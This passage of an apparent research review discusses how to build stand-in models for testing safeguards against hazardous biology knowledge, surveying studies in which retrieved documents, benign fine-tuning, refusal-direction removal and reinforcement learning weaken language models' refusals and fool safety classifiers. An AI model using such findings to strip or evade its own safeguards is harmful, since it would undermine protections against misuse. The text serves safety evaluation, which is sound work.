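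The main models were weak too. The team stopped training them once they reached 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, and the unfiltered model finished at 52.8%. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, scored 72.4%. A stronger model would probably make better use of a document, especially one that gives only part of the answer. It might also learn more from training on the same papers, so it is unclear whether the advantage of reading over training would grow or shrink.

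O'Brien and colleagues raise another objection to their own reading test. If a model needs a search tool to find hazardous information, a person could use the tool directly, and the model would add little. This objection is good for simple questions but weaker for tasks that require finding the right papers among thousands, understanding them and combining them. The open-book test measured none of that, because it supplied the right abstract each time. A stand-in could therefore score very well on such a test and still give a user little beyond what the documents already provide.

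### Whether trained-in facts are as usable as facts on the page

Researchers have also compared the two methods on harmless knowledge. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023) describes both as "knowledge injection" and compares how well they teach a trained model the contents of a given body of text. Fine-tuning here means further training on a comparatively small amount of data.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models to answer questions from memory and varied the share of examples whose answers the models didn't already know. The models learned these unfamiliar examples much more slowly than the ones that matched what they already knew. Their tendency to hallucinate, or state false things as fact, rose linearly as they learned more of the unfamiliar examples.

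It is therefore hard to decide when to stop training a stand-in. If training ends early, the model won't have learned many of the new facts, but if it continues until the model has learned them, the model may get more of the questions it used to answer correctly wrong. The experiment used questions with answers, and the effect may be different for a model that reads whole papers, as in *Deep Ignorance*.

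The mistakes may also have a pattern. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which the words of newly learned answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts. For example, a model that has just learned which beetle spreads the pear disease might name the same beetle when asked about a disease of apples. In a stand-in with hazardous knowledge, this could produce answers that look alarming but are wrong. An output classifier might still block them, and the tester would wrongly credit it with preventing harm. Somebody who knows the subject therefore has to check the answers before they count towards *c* or *d*.

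A successor would combine facts as well as recite them. Suppose a model learns from one paper that a beetle spreads the pear disease, and from another that the beetle can't survive a hard frost. To answer whether a cold winter would slow the disease, the model has to use both facts. If both papers are in its context, it can read the facts there, but if it was trained on them, it has to recall both, even though the question doesn't mention the beetle.

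*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) tested this kind of difference with new datasets whose contents the models couldn't have learned in their original training. The researchers gave models parts of the information, either in context or by fine-tuning, and then asked questions that required various kinds of generalisation. Fine-tuned models could generalise surprisingly narrowly, and models that read the information in context generalised better in some cases.

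The researchers also narrowed the difference by having a model draw inferences from the information in context and adding those inferences to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned models then generalised better on the new datasets and on other benchmarks. For the pear papers, the training data would include the conclusion that cold winters slow the disease as well as the two facts behind it. A stand-in trained this way might use its knowledge more like a successor would, but a tester would need new questions to tell whether it can combine facts or has only learned the conclusions in its training data.

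A later comparison, *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), found no general advantage for reading. It used formal languages, which are sets of strings built by exact rules, because experiments with ordinary text are hard to control. Models had to learn the rules either from examples in the prompt or by fine-tuning. Fine-tuned models did better on strings like the examples, and the two methods did equally well on strings of a different kind. Learning in context also depended more on which symbols the language used, even when the rules were the same. These results concern learning a rule from examples, whereas a stand-in has to recall and combine separate facts, so the study with made-up information is probably the better guide.

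The experiments on knowledge conflicts showed that models don't always follow what they read. But when a document is correct and the model accepts it, current evidence suggests that the model can often use those facts more flexibly than facts it learned in a short round of fine-tuning.

It is still unclear whether a model given documents or a model trained on them better resembles a successor, which will have learned most of its facts during its original training, from many texts over a long time. The 2024 experiments on hallucination support the view that models get most of their factual knowledge during that training and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use it. A tester could get some idea of how well a model combines such facts by asking the present model two-step questions about a harmless subject it already knows well, such as common garden pests. If the trained stand-in scores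 much lower than that on two-step questions about its new subject, even when it can recall each fact separately, it probably understates what a successor could do, while a stand-in with documents that scores much higher probably overstates it.

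## Experiments that add documents: what happens to refusals

A stand-in built with documents tests refusals fairly only if the documents add knowledge without changing the model's willingness to help. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had no refusal training, so they could not show whether documents change that willingness. Five other studies gave documents to models that do refuse. These studies examined the safety of products that look things up and did not try to forecast successors, but their comparisons show what else a tester changes when adding a document.

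### Unsafe answers from harmless paragraphs

An and colleagues asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with five paragraphs from Wikipedia. A retriever picked the paragraphs by matching words in the question, and the researchers instructed the models to use only those paragraphs. A separate model, Llama Guard 2, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Nobody had tampered with the paragraphs or disguised the questions.

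Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers when given documents. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and those answers spread from seven of the 16 risk categories to all 16. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share stayed at about 1% or less. Zephyr, a model without safety training, gave unsafe answers to almost 40% of the questions with or without documents.

Wikipedia did not supply most of the harmful answers. An and colleagues had two models check the paragraphs, and only 5.3% of the sets of five paragraphs contained a harmful answer. With the harmless sets, Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers to 7.9% of questions, and these made up 81.8% of all its unsafe answers. In some cases the model used harmless information to give harmful advice, such as using a passage about how police track vehicles by GPS to advise on evading the police.

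As predicted, the paragraphs mainly raised *b*, the chance that the model complies. Added knowledge therefore explains less than half of the rise from 0.3% to 9.2%.

Gemma-7B seemed to be an exception, because its unsafe answers fell from 3.4% to 2.2% when it was given harmless paragraphs. An and colleagues then gave all the models 445 harmless questions with paragraphs that contained the answers. Gemma answered only 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, often because it wrongly concluded that the paragraphs were irrelevant. The other ten models answered between 63.6% and 77.8% correctly and refused less than 5%. Gemma looked safe because it was bad at reading the paragraphs, so testing with a stand-in built from it would still risk mistaking a lack of ability for safety, which is the problem stand-ins are meant to solve.

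Documents can also make a red team's attacks fail. An and colleagues used two automated methods that search for text to add to a question to get the model to answer it. Text that worked on Llama-3-8B without documents mostly failed when documents were present. When the methods searched with five fixed documents in place, they succeeded again, but less often once the altered question made the retriever pick different documents. A red team that reuses its old attacks on a document stand-in could therefore conclude that the safeguards stopped them when the documents did. It should develop its attacks on the stand-in and keep the documents fixed.

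### Separating the answer from the subject

Retrieved paragraphs make the prompt longer, put a dangerous subject in it and sometimes supply the answer. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested these effects separately. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write harmful questions from Wikipedia articles and used 346 of them, on subjects from fraud to weapons. They asked five open models each question under four conditions: with no documents, with the article that held the answer, with articles on the same subject but without the answer, and with random articles on subjects such as gardening. Another model checked that the article chosen for its answer contained at least part of the answer and that the others on the same subject did not.

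This table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly. An answer counted as correct if it conveyed at least one of the specific facts or methods in a reference answer.

| Model | No documents | Answer present | Same subject, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
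| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

These figures don't separate knowledge from willingness to answer. Llama's rise from 6.4% to 41.3% could mean that it got the answers from the article, or that it could already answer many of the questions and refused less often. Testing a helpful-only version of Llama on the same questions without documents would have shown how many it could already answer, but the experiment didn't include this test.

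When Llama and Phi failed to answer a harmful question, they were probably refusing or evading in most cases. Poor reading doesn't explain the low scores this time, because all five models answered at least 82% of the harmless questions correctly when given the source text. The articles also contained enough to answer nearly all the harmful questions, since Ministral answered 90.7% of them correctly.

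Indira Saravanan and Fraser also measured how many answers were unsafe, using other models as judges. All five models gave the most unsafe answers when the article contained the answer and the fewest with random articles, so length alone doesn't weaken refusals. With articles on the same subject, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave about as many unsafe answers as they did without documents, or fewer. Phi gave slightly more than it did without documents, and Qwen gave many more.

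### Refusing on principle and failing to find the answer

When Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked Phi about a method of causing fatal car accidents that a certain book describes, it declined because the subject was dangerous. When they added articles on gardening, it declined because the articles didn't mention the book. The low figures for random articles therefore don't mean that the articles made the model more principled. A later model might also refuse because the subject is dangerous, but if it knew what was in the book, it wouldn't refuse because the articles didn't mention it.

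Refusals for lack of information generally became more common when the added articles were on the same subject, and more common still when they were random. Counting them together with refusals on principle overrates the safeguards, so testers have to record why the model refused. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to sort the refusals, and it agreed with human annotators on about 85% of a sample of 100. Most disagreements were over answers that first said the documents lacked the information and then supplied it anyway, which the annotators didn't count as refusals.

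In every condition with documents, the prompt instructed the model to answer only from them, which encourages refusals for lack of information. A model that was willing to help but followed this instruction would say that the documents didn't contain the answer, and the tester couldn't tell that it was willing. The articles on the same subject may therefore have weakened refusals more than the results show. An and colleagues also tried a prompt that let the models use their own knowledge, and the share of unsafe answers hardly changed, but their models had often used their own knowledge even when told not to.

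### How far the judges agree

Indira Saravanan and Fraser used three models as safety judges: Llama Guard 3 from Meta, ShieldGemma from Google and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI. They counted an answer as unsafe if at least two of the three said so. To see how well any two judges agreed, they calculated Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of answers on which the two judges agree and *p<sub>e</sub>* the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Llama Guard and WildGuard reached 0.66, but ShieldGemma reached only 0.47 with one of them and 0.48 with the other.

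The judges flagged between 14% and 20% of the answers, so two of them labelling at random at those rates would have agreed on roughly 72%. A kappa of 0.47 then corresponds to agreement on about 85% of answers. This figure is high partly because most answers are harmless and easy to agree on. The disagreements are concentrated among the answers that may be harmful.

The gaps between judges are larger on particular subjects. ShieldGemma flagged 33.0% of the answers about chemical weapons, and Llama Guard flagged 15.8%. On cyberattacks, ShieldGemma flagged 4.2% and Llama Guard 24.0%. The differences between the four document conditions looked much the same with any of the judges, so a tester can compare conditions if the judge stays the same. The absolute failure rate is less reliable because changing the judge could double it. The benchmark had only five questions on biological weapons, too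 few to support a conclusion.

### Pages that argue against the request

For their AgentReveal experiments, Nawal and colleagues took 320 harmful requests and collected 1,405 real web pages on the same subjects. A model rated each page from 1 (opposes the request) to 5 (fully provides what was requested). They tested eight open models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters, and GPT-4o scored the harmfulness of every answer from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

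| Condition | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Page pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| Page fetched by the model while handling the request | 2.66 |
| Unrelated page fetched by the model | 1.72 |

Most of the increase came from giving the model a relevant page, and having the model fetch it added a little more. In another condition, the model fetched the page in response to a harmless message, and the harmful request came in the next message. Harmfulness was then 2.44, about the same as with pasted text. Nawal and colleagues infer that a model is less likely to refuse a request once it has begun to act on it.

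Pages that opposed the request also increased harm, to an average of 2.25. One of these pages told building wardens how to respond to a bomb threat. A Qwen model that had refused to write such a threat wrote one after fetching the page.

The effect was smaller in six closed models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When requests for copyrighted text are excluded, opposing pages raised harmfulness in all six, but by less than 0.1 in three of them. On requests about chemistry and biology, harmfulness didn't rise in GPT-4, o4-mini or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have replaced all six, but the results suggest that documents may weaken refusals in a well-defended commercial model much less than the average for open models implies.

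Nawal and colleagues then tried to find out where the harmful content came from. They gave two Qwen models 100 requests each, along with opposing pages. The answer was more harmful with the page than without it in 26 cases for one model and 28 for the other. Around 90% of the three-word sequences in these answers didn't appear on the page. They also got each model to answer without the page and without its usual refusals, to see what it already knew. In 21 of the 25 cases that allowed a comparison, the answer given with the page was closer in wording to this unrestricted answer than to the page.

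They also rewrote some of the pages, replacing dangerous terms with neutral ones and keeping the warnings. For the smaller Qwen model, the estimated chance that an answer would open with a refusal was 83% without a page, 18% with the original page and 65% with the rewritten one. The page's subject therefore seems to affect refusals more than its warnings do. The estimate is rough because it is based on the first word or part of a word of the answer, and words such as "I" counted as signs of refusal.

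### When the model looks things up itself

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with agents built from them that could search Wikipedia or the web. It also tested "uncensored" versions of the four open models, in which the internal directions linked to refusal had been removed. On one of two sets of harmful requests, Llama 3.2 3B refused 82% on its own, 65% with Wikipedia and about 62% with the web. Its uncensored version refused 58%, so searching lowered refusals almost as much as removing those directions did. For Qwen 2.5 3B, searching Wikipedia had a much smaller effect than removing them. The model refused 90% on its own and 62% with Wikipedia, while its uncensored version refused 10%.

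A single document from a single search was enough to weaken the Llama agent's refusals. Neither several rounds of searching with ten documents each nor a better search method that found about three times as many of the relevant documents made much further difference. Yu and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of retrieved text changes how a model behaves. An and colleagues also found that one paragraph was enough to make models less safe, although in their tests more paragraphs reduced safety further.

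The mere presence of documents does not always make a model less safe. Random articles made the models in RAG-Safety-Bench safer, and unrelated pages in AgentReveal barely changed average harmfulness. An agent also has different instructions and tools from a plain model, so documents may not be the only reason the two behave differently. Yu and colleagues suggest that instructions to search and answer may override the instructions about safety. When they added reminders to consider safety, the Llama web agent's refusal rate rose from 62% to 79% in one setup, while Mistral's fell from 57% to 55%.

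Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, studied the step before the page arrives. They gave seven open models 296 harmful requests, each with a web address. A model could read the page only by calling a tool to fetch it, and could also answer without doing so. The overall chance of a harmful answer is therefore

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{call})\,P(\text{harm}\mid\text{call})+P(\text{no call})\,P(\text{harm}\mid\text{no call})$$

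On average across the seven models, 74.5% of tool calls were followed by a harmful answer. A model tends to fetch pages for requests it would already help with, so this figure doesn't show the effect of reading the page. Llama-3.1-8B called the tool for 70.3% of the requests and gave harmful answers to 60.1% of those, but to none of the others. Mistral-7B called it for only 7.8% but answered 64.5% of the remaining requests harmfully from memory, for a total harmful-answer rate of 67.2%. A tester who scored only the answers that followed a call would have mistaken Mistral-7B for the safest of the seven.

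If a tester lets a stand-in model choose when to look something up, the model will mostly do so for requests it was likely to answer anyway. A successor would have its knowledge available for every request, so the tester should supply the documents each time.

The action in the request affected these calls more than its subject did. In 147 requests, replacing the action with a neutral one changed the call rate by an average of 19 percentage points, while replacing the subject changed it by 8. The comparison is rough because the replacements also altered the wording and sometimes made the request less natural. Still, it suggests that testers should keep the requested action the same across conditions, even when the documents change.

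A model can write a refusal and still retrieve the page. In 33.6% of the harmful cases where a model called the tool, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn. The tester therefore has to grade the final answer, which the model writes after it receives the page.

### What documents do to a filter

The worked example assumed that an input classifier would block more requests if it could read the documents. Nawal and colleagues tested a similar assumption with Llama Guard 3. They gave it 577 pairs of a harmful request and a web page. In half of the pairs, the page opposed the request, and in the other half it provided the requested content.

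| What Llama Guard read | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | 97.1% |
| Page alone | 45.6% |
| Harmful request and page | 86.1% |
| Neutral request to summarise, and page | 35.0% |

Adding the page made the classifier miss more of the openly harmful requests, contrary to the assumption. It already flagged almost all of them without the page, so the page could only interfere with detection. For the neutral request, the page had the expected effect, raising the share flagged from zero to 35.0%. Red-teamers usually disguise what they want, so the neutral request is probably closer to a realistic test. However, the researchers put the page where Llama Guard normally takes the assistant's answer, and a classifier that reads documents as part of the prompt might react differently.

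In either case, the result supports hiding the documents from the input classifier, which should see only what it would see with a successor.

Nawal and colleagues also used Llama Guard as an exchange classifier, which read both the request and the answer. It cut the share of harmful answers from 24.6% to 3.6% without pages and from 46.4% to 5.1% with fetched pages. It therefore missed about 15% of the harmful answers without pages and about 11% with them, which fits the prediction that a classifier will catch answers from a document stand-in somewhat more easily. The false-alarm rate also rose with pages, from 7–9% to 21–25%, so a developer who relied on the stand-in might expect the classifier to block more harmless answers than it would with a successor.

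Shorter documents still make models more willing to give harmful answers. In six of the models, 22.2% of answers were harmful without a page, 46.9% with the full page, 38.9% with a 400-word summary of it, and 45.4% with only its most relevant passages.

### Why the studies disagree about harmless documents

An and colleagues found that harmless documents on the subject of a request weaken refusals, and Nawal and colleagues found that even pages opposing the request do so. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a clear effect in only one of five models. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. AgentReveal and RAG-Safety-Bench both tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. In AgentReveal, opposing pages raised harmfulness by 0.93 for Qwen and 0.17 for Llama, and lowered it by 0.05 for Gemma. In RAG-Safety-Bench, only Qwen of the three became clearly less safe when given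 related articles. Four of the eight models in AgentReveal are from the Qwen family, and opposing pages raised their harmfulness scores by an average of 0.70, compared with 0.20 for the other four.

The two studies still don't agree completely. In AgentReveal, pages that discussed a subject without providing what the request asked for raised harmfulness by about 0.4 for both Llama and Gemma. The closest match in RAG-Safety-Bench, its related articles, had no such effect on either model. The models in AgentReveal fetched the pages themselves, which may explain some of the difference. AgentReveal's Llama result is also doubtful, because almost half of Llama's outputs after fetching a page were further tool calls instead of written answers.

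The studies also use "harmless" to mean different things. An and colleagues checked whether their paragraphs were unsafe, but a passage about GPS trackers can pass that check and still help a fugitive. Indira Saravanan and Fraser kept only questions that the related articles didn't answer even in part. Their questions all had specific answers, whereas the other two studies included writing tasks, such as a speech denying climate change, for which almost any page on the subject provides material. A stand-in with hazardous scientific knowledge is mostly for testing requests with specific answers, so RAG-Safety-Bench is the better guide. Its results suggest that related documents weaken refusals a little or not at all in most models and a lot in a few, so a tester can't know how they affect a particular model without measuring it.

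The studies looked at different cases, so they also seem to disagree about whether the harm comes from the page or from the model's memory. Nawal and colleagues traced harmful answers to pages that opposed the request and had little harmful content to copy, which suggests the harm came from memory. In RAG-Safety-Bench, Llama gave the correct answer to 41.3% of questions when the article contained it and to only 4.3% when the articles were merely related, so the page clearly mattered. Harm can come from both sources in the same model. For a stand-in, only the harm that depends on the page counts as added knowledge.

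### The control conditions a document stand-in needs

To tell these effects apart, a tester has to run the same requests several times.

| Run | What it measures |
|---|---|
| No documents | The present model's ordinary compliance |
| Random documents | The effect of a longer prompt and of the instruction to use documents |
| Documents on the subject without the answer | The effect of the subject on willingness, and harm from the model's memory |
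| Documents with the answer | All of these effects together with the added knowledge |
| Helpful-only version, with and without the answer | What the model already knew and what the documents add |
| Harmless questions about the documents | Whether the model can read them |

The documents should be about equally long in each run. Indira Saravanan and Fraser gave the models one article when it held the answer and usually three when it didn't, so the amount of text changed along with its content. The tester should also paste the documents in, keep the same instruction throughout and allow the model to use its own knowledge. Otherwise, refusals for lack of information will hide how willing the model is to answer.

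In a hypothetical test, a model complies with 20% of requests without documents, 30% with documents on the subject that lack the answer, and 45% with documents that contain it. Ten of the 25 percentage points of increase appear even without the answer, so the tester shouldn't expect them in a successor. The other 15 may appear because the model now has the answer, in which case a successor might also comply more often, or because the model has a text to repeat, which a successor wouldn't have.

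A tester could avoid the problem by measuring willingness and knowledge in separate runs. For each request, the tester would record whether the ordinary model tries to help without documents, even if its answer is wrong, and whether the helpful-only version answers correctly with documents. If the ordinary model tries to help with 20 of 100 requests, and the helpful-only version answers 16 of those 20 correctly, the tester would forecast that the successor will give correct and harmful answers to 16% of the requests. This works only if knowing more about a subject doesn't make a model more or less willing to discuss it. Adding documents can't test that assumption, because the test requires a model that already has the knowledge and is given no documents.

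## Experiments that change the weights: what happens to refusals

A tester who trains hazardous knowledge into a model needs to keep its refusals unchanged. Removing refusals while leaving knowledge mostly intact is easy. Bowen and colleagues used a short round of training to produce helpful-only models, which refused far fewer dangerous chemistry requests but scored about the same on WMDP's multiple-choice chemistry questions. Adding knowledge without losing refusals is harder, because even training on harmless text can make a model comply with harmful requests. If this happens to a model standing in for a successor, the tester learns how well refusals survive further training but little about the successor.

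### Losing refusals to harmless data

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat gave more harmful answers on average after being fine-tuned on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) describe this experiment in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. Other researchers found the same effect after training a model on school maths.

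The loss can be large and quick. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmless examples from Alpaca. They did this once by adjusting all the weights and once with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each table of weights *W* and learns a small correction to it:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, *B* might have 16 columns and *A* 16 rows. Training then adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The table shows how often each version answered harmful requests unsafely and its score on the general knowledge test MMLU.

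| Training | Unsafe answers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% |

The fully fine-tuned versions would be poor stand-ins even if they still refused, because a score of 28.0% on MMLU is close to guessing. That loss of general knowledge suggests the training settings were harsh, and a developer would probably use gentler ones. LoRA did much better, but its protection faded as the training data grew, and teaching a whole subject takes a lot of data. Qwen2.5-7B held up better, with 9.1% of its answers unsafe after LoRA training on 5,000 examples.

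Guo and colleagues argue that the retrained model still recognises harmful requests but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. They restored almost all of the retrained model's preference for refusing by copying in the original model's last-layer activations, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because those activations almost directly determine the next word. The small number of examples needed to restore refusals is better evidence. Ten examples of refusals were enough after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 after training on 5,000.

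### When refusals survive

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found much smaller losses. They trained four models with LoRA on five datasets, four of which let them check whether the model had improved at the task. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the data and then rarer again. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they started.

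Their results on a set of science questions look like what a stand-in needs. Llama-8B's accuracy rose from 48.1% to 74.1%, while its rate of harmful answers fell from 5.1% to 3.6%. Qwen-8B's accuracy rose from 23.7% to 77.7%, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 6.8% to 5.7%. But Qwen-8B's starting accuracy was no better than guessing among four options, so it probably understates how much science the model already knew. Some of the improvement may have come from learning how to reason through the questions and set out the answers.

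The safety figures also come from Llama Guard, which classified answers as harmful or harmless but did not check for refusals, so a model that complies with a vague or harmless answer passes. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured compliance directly in the models trained on Alpaca, it was generally higher than harmfulness, and in the smallest model the two often moved in opposite directions. A tester estimating *b*, the chance that the model complies, should therefore measure compliance directly.

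Llama Guard made the opposite mistake when judging models trained on ARC, a set of school science questions with one-letter answers. Qwen-4B's harmfulness rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7% after this training, but these models often answered harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard labelled many of those letters unsafe. Multiple-choice questions are therefore a bad way to teach a stand-in, though they are convenient for testing it.

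Results are also mixed for public fine-tuned models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compared such models with the ones they came from and found uneven losses rather than a general collapse.

### Papers, questions and unfamiliar text

To separate the effect of new content from the effect of training itself, Fraser and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to the questions in Alpaca and Dolly. It ended up much less harmful than copies trained on the datasets' original answers. Most of the loss of safety therefore seems to come from the content or style of unfamiliar text, at least in this very small model.

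This affects the choice of text for the benign-training control. If the control is trained on articles that resemble what the model would already write, it will keep more of its refusals than the stand-in. The tester would then blame hazardous knowledge for a loss of refusals that any unfamiliar text would have caused. The control should be trained on papers about pear diseases that are as unfamiliar to the model as the hazardous subject, in the same format and quantity.

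Training on questions with answers may weaken refusals more than training on plain papers. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes training three models on harmless answers to harmless requests that they had tended to refuse. The models then complied with harmful requests more often. A cautious model would probably refuse many questions about toxins or viruses, so training it on answers to them may also teach it to comply. Research papers should be safer because they contain no requests, but their unfamiliarity can still weaken refusals. None of these studies compared the two kinds of data directly.

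Studies of fine-tuning on particular subjects are inconclusive. *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on cybersecurity data raised models' knowledge and made them less safe. That dataset imitates malicious requests, so the examples of compliance may have reduced safety more than the subject did. *SafeAnchor* (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, then law, then code. Even with an existing method for protecting refusals, the model's safety score fell from 91.4 to 67.4. A stand-in trained on several hazardous subjects could lose some of its refusals with each one.

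### Methods that protect refusals

Some methods protect refusals mainly by preventing the model from learning. SafeLoRA, which Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested, measures how the original safety training changed the model's weights. If a LoRA correction departs too far from that change, SafeLoRA pulls it back. When Llama-8B learned school maths, the safest version cut harmful answers from 6.9% to 2.5%, but accuracy fell from 68.5% to 49.7%. The model had scored 45.9% before the maths training, so most of the accuracy gained from that training was lost.

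The method in *SafeAnchor* kept 93.2% of the original safety score and came within 1.3 points of ordinary LoRA on the subjects themselves. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports that a model can learn school maths while keeping most of its safety. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusals as a kind of forgetting and borrows methods that help models learn new tasks without losing old ones. These methods are promising for stand-ins, but gaining skill at maths or law differs from learning a large body of new facts, so a tester would have to repeat the closed-book test after using them.

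Refusals also last longer if the developer teaches them earlier. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that models trained for safety from the start lost little of it after fine-tuning on school maths, while models that learned it only in later instruction training lost more. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) found a similar difference in models trained to reflect on whether text is safe. Fine-tuning on the same hazardous papers might therefore remove the refusals from one company's model and barely affect another's.

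### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

OpenAI deliberately removed the refusals from a version of gpt-oss before releasing the model, whose weights anyone can download, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested how dangerous a skilled attacker with millions of dollars of computing could make it. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought refusals close to 0%. They also trained it to use a web browser for biology tasks.

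SecureBio, a non-profit, ran the resulting model on four outside biology tests. On average it scored about the same as o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, and about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model, with browsing. On OpenAI's own four biology tests, it scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three.

The study estimates a ceiling on capability, meaning the most the model could contribute without safeguards. It can't show how well refusals work, because the researchers had trained them away, and it included no classifiers. In terms of the steps from request to answer, *b* was close to 1 by design. Such a model could serve as the helpful-only version in a safeguard test. Wallace and colleagues note that their datasets were small and their tools simple, so the true ceiling may be higher.

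The study also cannot show whether reading or training makes the better stand-in. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browser. On a test with long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused, while the retrained one did better than human experts. They also tested a version without refusals or the biology training, which helps to isolate the effect of refusals. But the biology training both taught the model to search and gave it facts. Separating these effects would require training one copy on biology without a browser and another to browse without the biology data, then testing each with and without a browser.

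The training data also included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, so a high WMDP score from this model would prove little. A tester who builds a stand-in has to keep the test questions out of its training data.

Wallace and colleagues infer from another comparison that an attacker might not quickly gain much by adding removed biology data back. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's original training but not in that of o4-mini, a model of similar general ability. After training to remove refusals from both, they did about equally well on biology. But halving a dataset probably leaves most facts somewhere in the rest, and the much stricter filters that O'Brien and colleagues used did leave a clear gap. Wallace and colleagues also say that restoring the removed documents might make the model more capable.

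### Teaching the answer and the refusal together

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) trained models on hazardous answers and taught them to refuse the corresponding questions. They wanted the models to refuse dangerous biology without also refusing ordinary virology, but the resulting models also have both the knowledge and the refusals that a stand-in needs.

They began with 5,000 of the hazardous biology papers collected for WMDP, mixed with 10,000 passages from Wikipedia. They inserted a special symbol, used nowhere else, before each sentence that a scoring program rated as hazardous. The program rated about 40% of the sentences in the biology papers as hazardous. They then trained the model on the whole collection.

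In the next stage, the training data contained 2,000 hazardous questions with their answers, each answer preceded by the marker. It also contained 500 of the same questions with refusals and no marker, and about 7,000 ordinary examples. The model learned to give the hazardous answer after the marker and to refuse without it. A company that serves the model to users never inserts the marker. The table gives the multiple-choice results for Qwen2.5-14B.

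| Model | WMDP-Bio correct | WMDP-Bio refused | Virology correct | Virology refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 0.0% | 53.6% | 0.0% |
| Retrained, marker present | 80.4% | 0.0% | 53.6% | 0.0% |
| Retrained, no marker | 10.1% | 86.3% | 45.2% | 25.3% |

The retrained model kept its hazardous knowledge and refused most questions about it, but it also refused a quarter of the virology questions. When Lee and colleagues removed the answer options, a version trained for open questions refused 87.9% of the WMDP-Bio questions and 30.1% of the virology questions. A model given ordinary refusal training on the same data, without the hazardous answers, refused 94.7% and 48.2%, respectively.

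A tester could use the marker to measure both knowledge and refusals in the same weights, asking questions with the marker to test what the model knows and without it to test whether the model refuses. This still worked after an extra round of refusal training. The model answered 43.6% of the open hazardous questions correctly with the marker, about as many as the original model, and 1.3% without it.

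The experiment doesn't show that the method can produce a more knowledgeable model. The score with the marker was only 1.2 points above the original model's, and Lee and colleagues describe the method as a way to keep knowledge, not add it. They started from models that already did well on WMDP-Bio. A better test would start with a model that lacks the knowledge, such as one of the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* after chat training, and check whether its closed-book score rises without a drop in refusals.

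The refusals were also new rather than preserved from the original model, which refused only 0.5% of the open WMDP-Bio questions. *Token Buncher* (2025) points out that many WMDP questions ask for harmless specialist knowledge and that people don't usually class them as harmful requests. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B refused almost no WMDP questions in multiple-choice format, including those they mostly refused when asked openly. A successor will have the developer's own refusal training, which may be broader or weaker than refusals built around hazardous biology questions. A tester who borrows the method should therefore replace Lee and colleagues' refusals with the developer's usual refusal data and test with open requests for harmful help.

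Lee and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on whether knowledge itself changes refusals. They varied the share of correct answers in the hazardous training examples from 30% to 100%, and measured how selective each resulting model's refusals were:

$$\text{selectivity}=1-\frac{\text{refusal rate on MMLU}}{\text{refusal rate on WMDP-Bio}}$$

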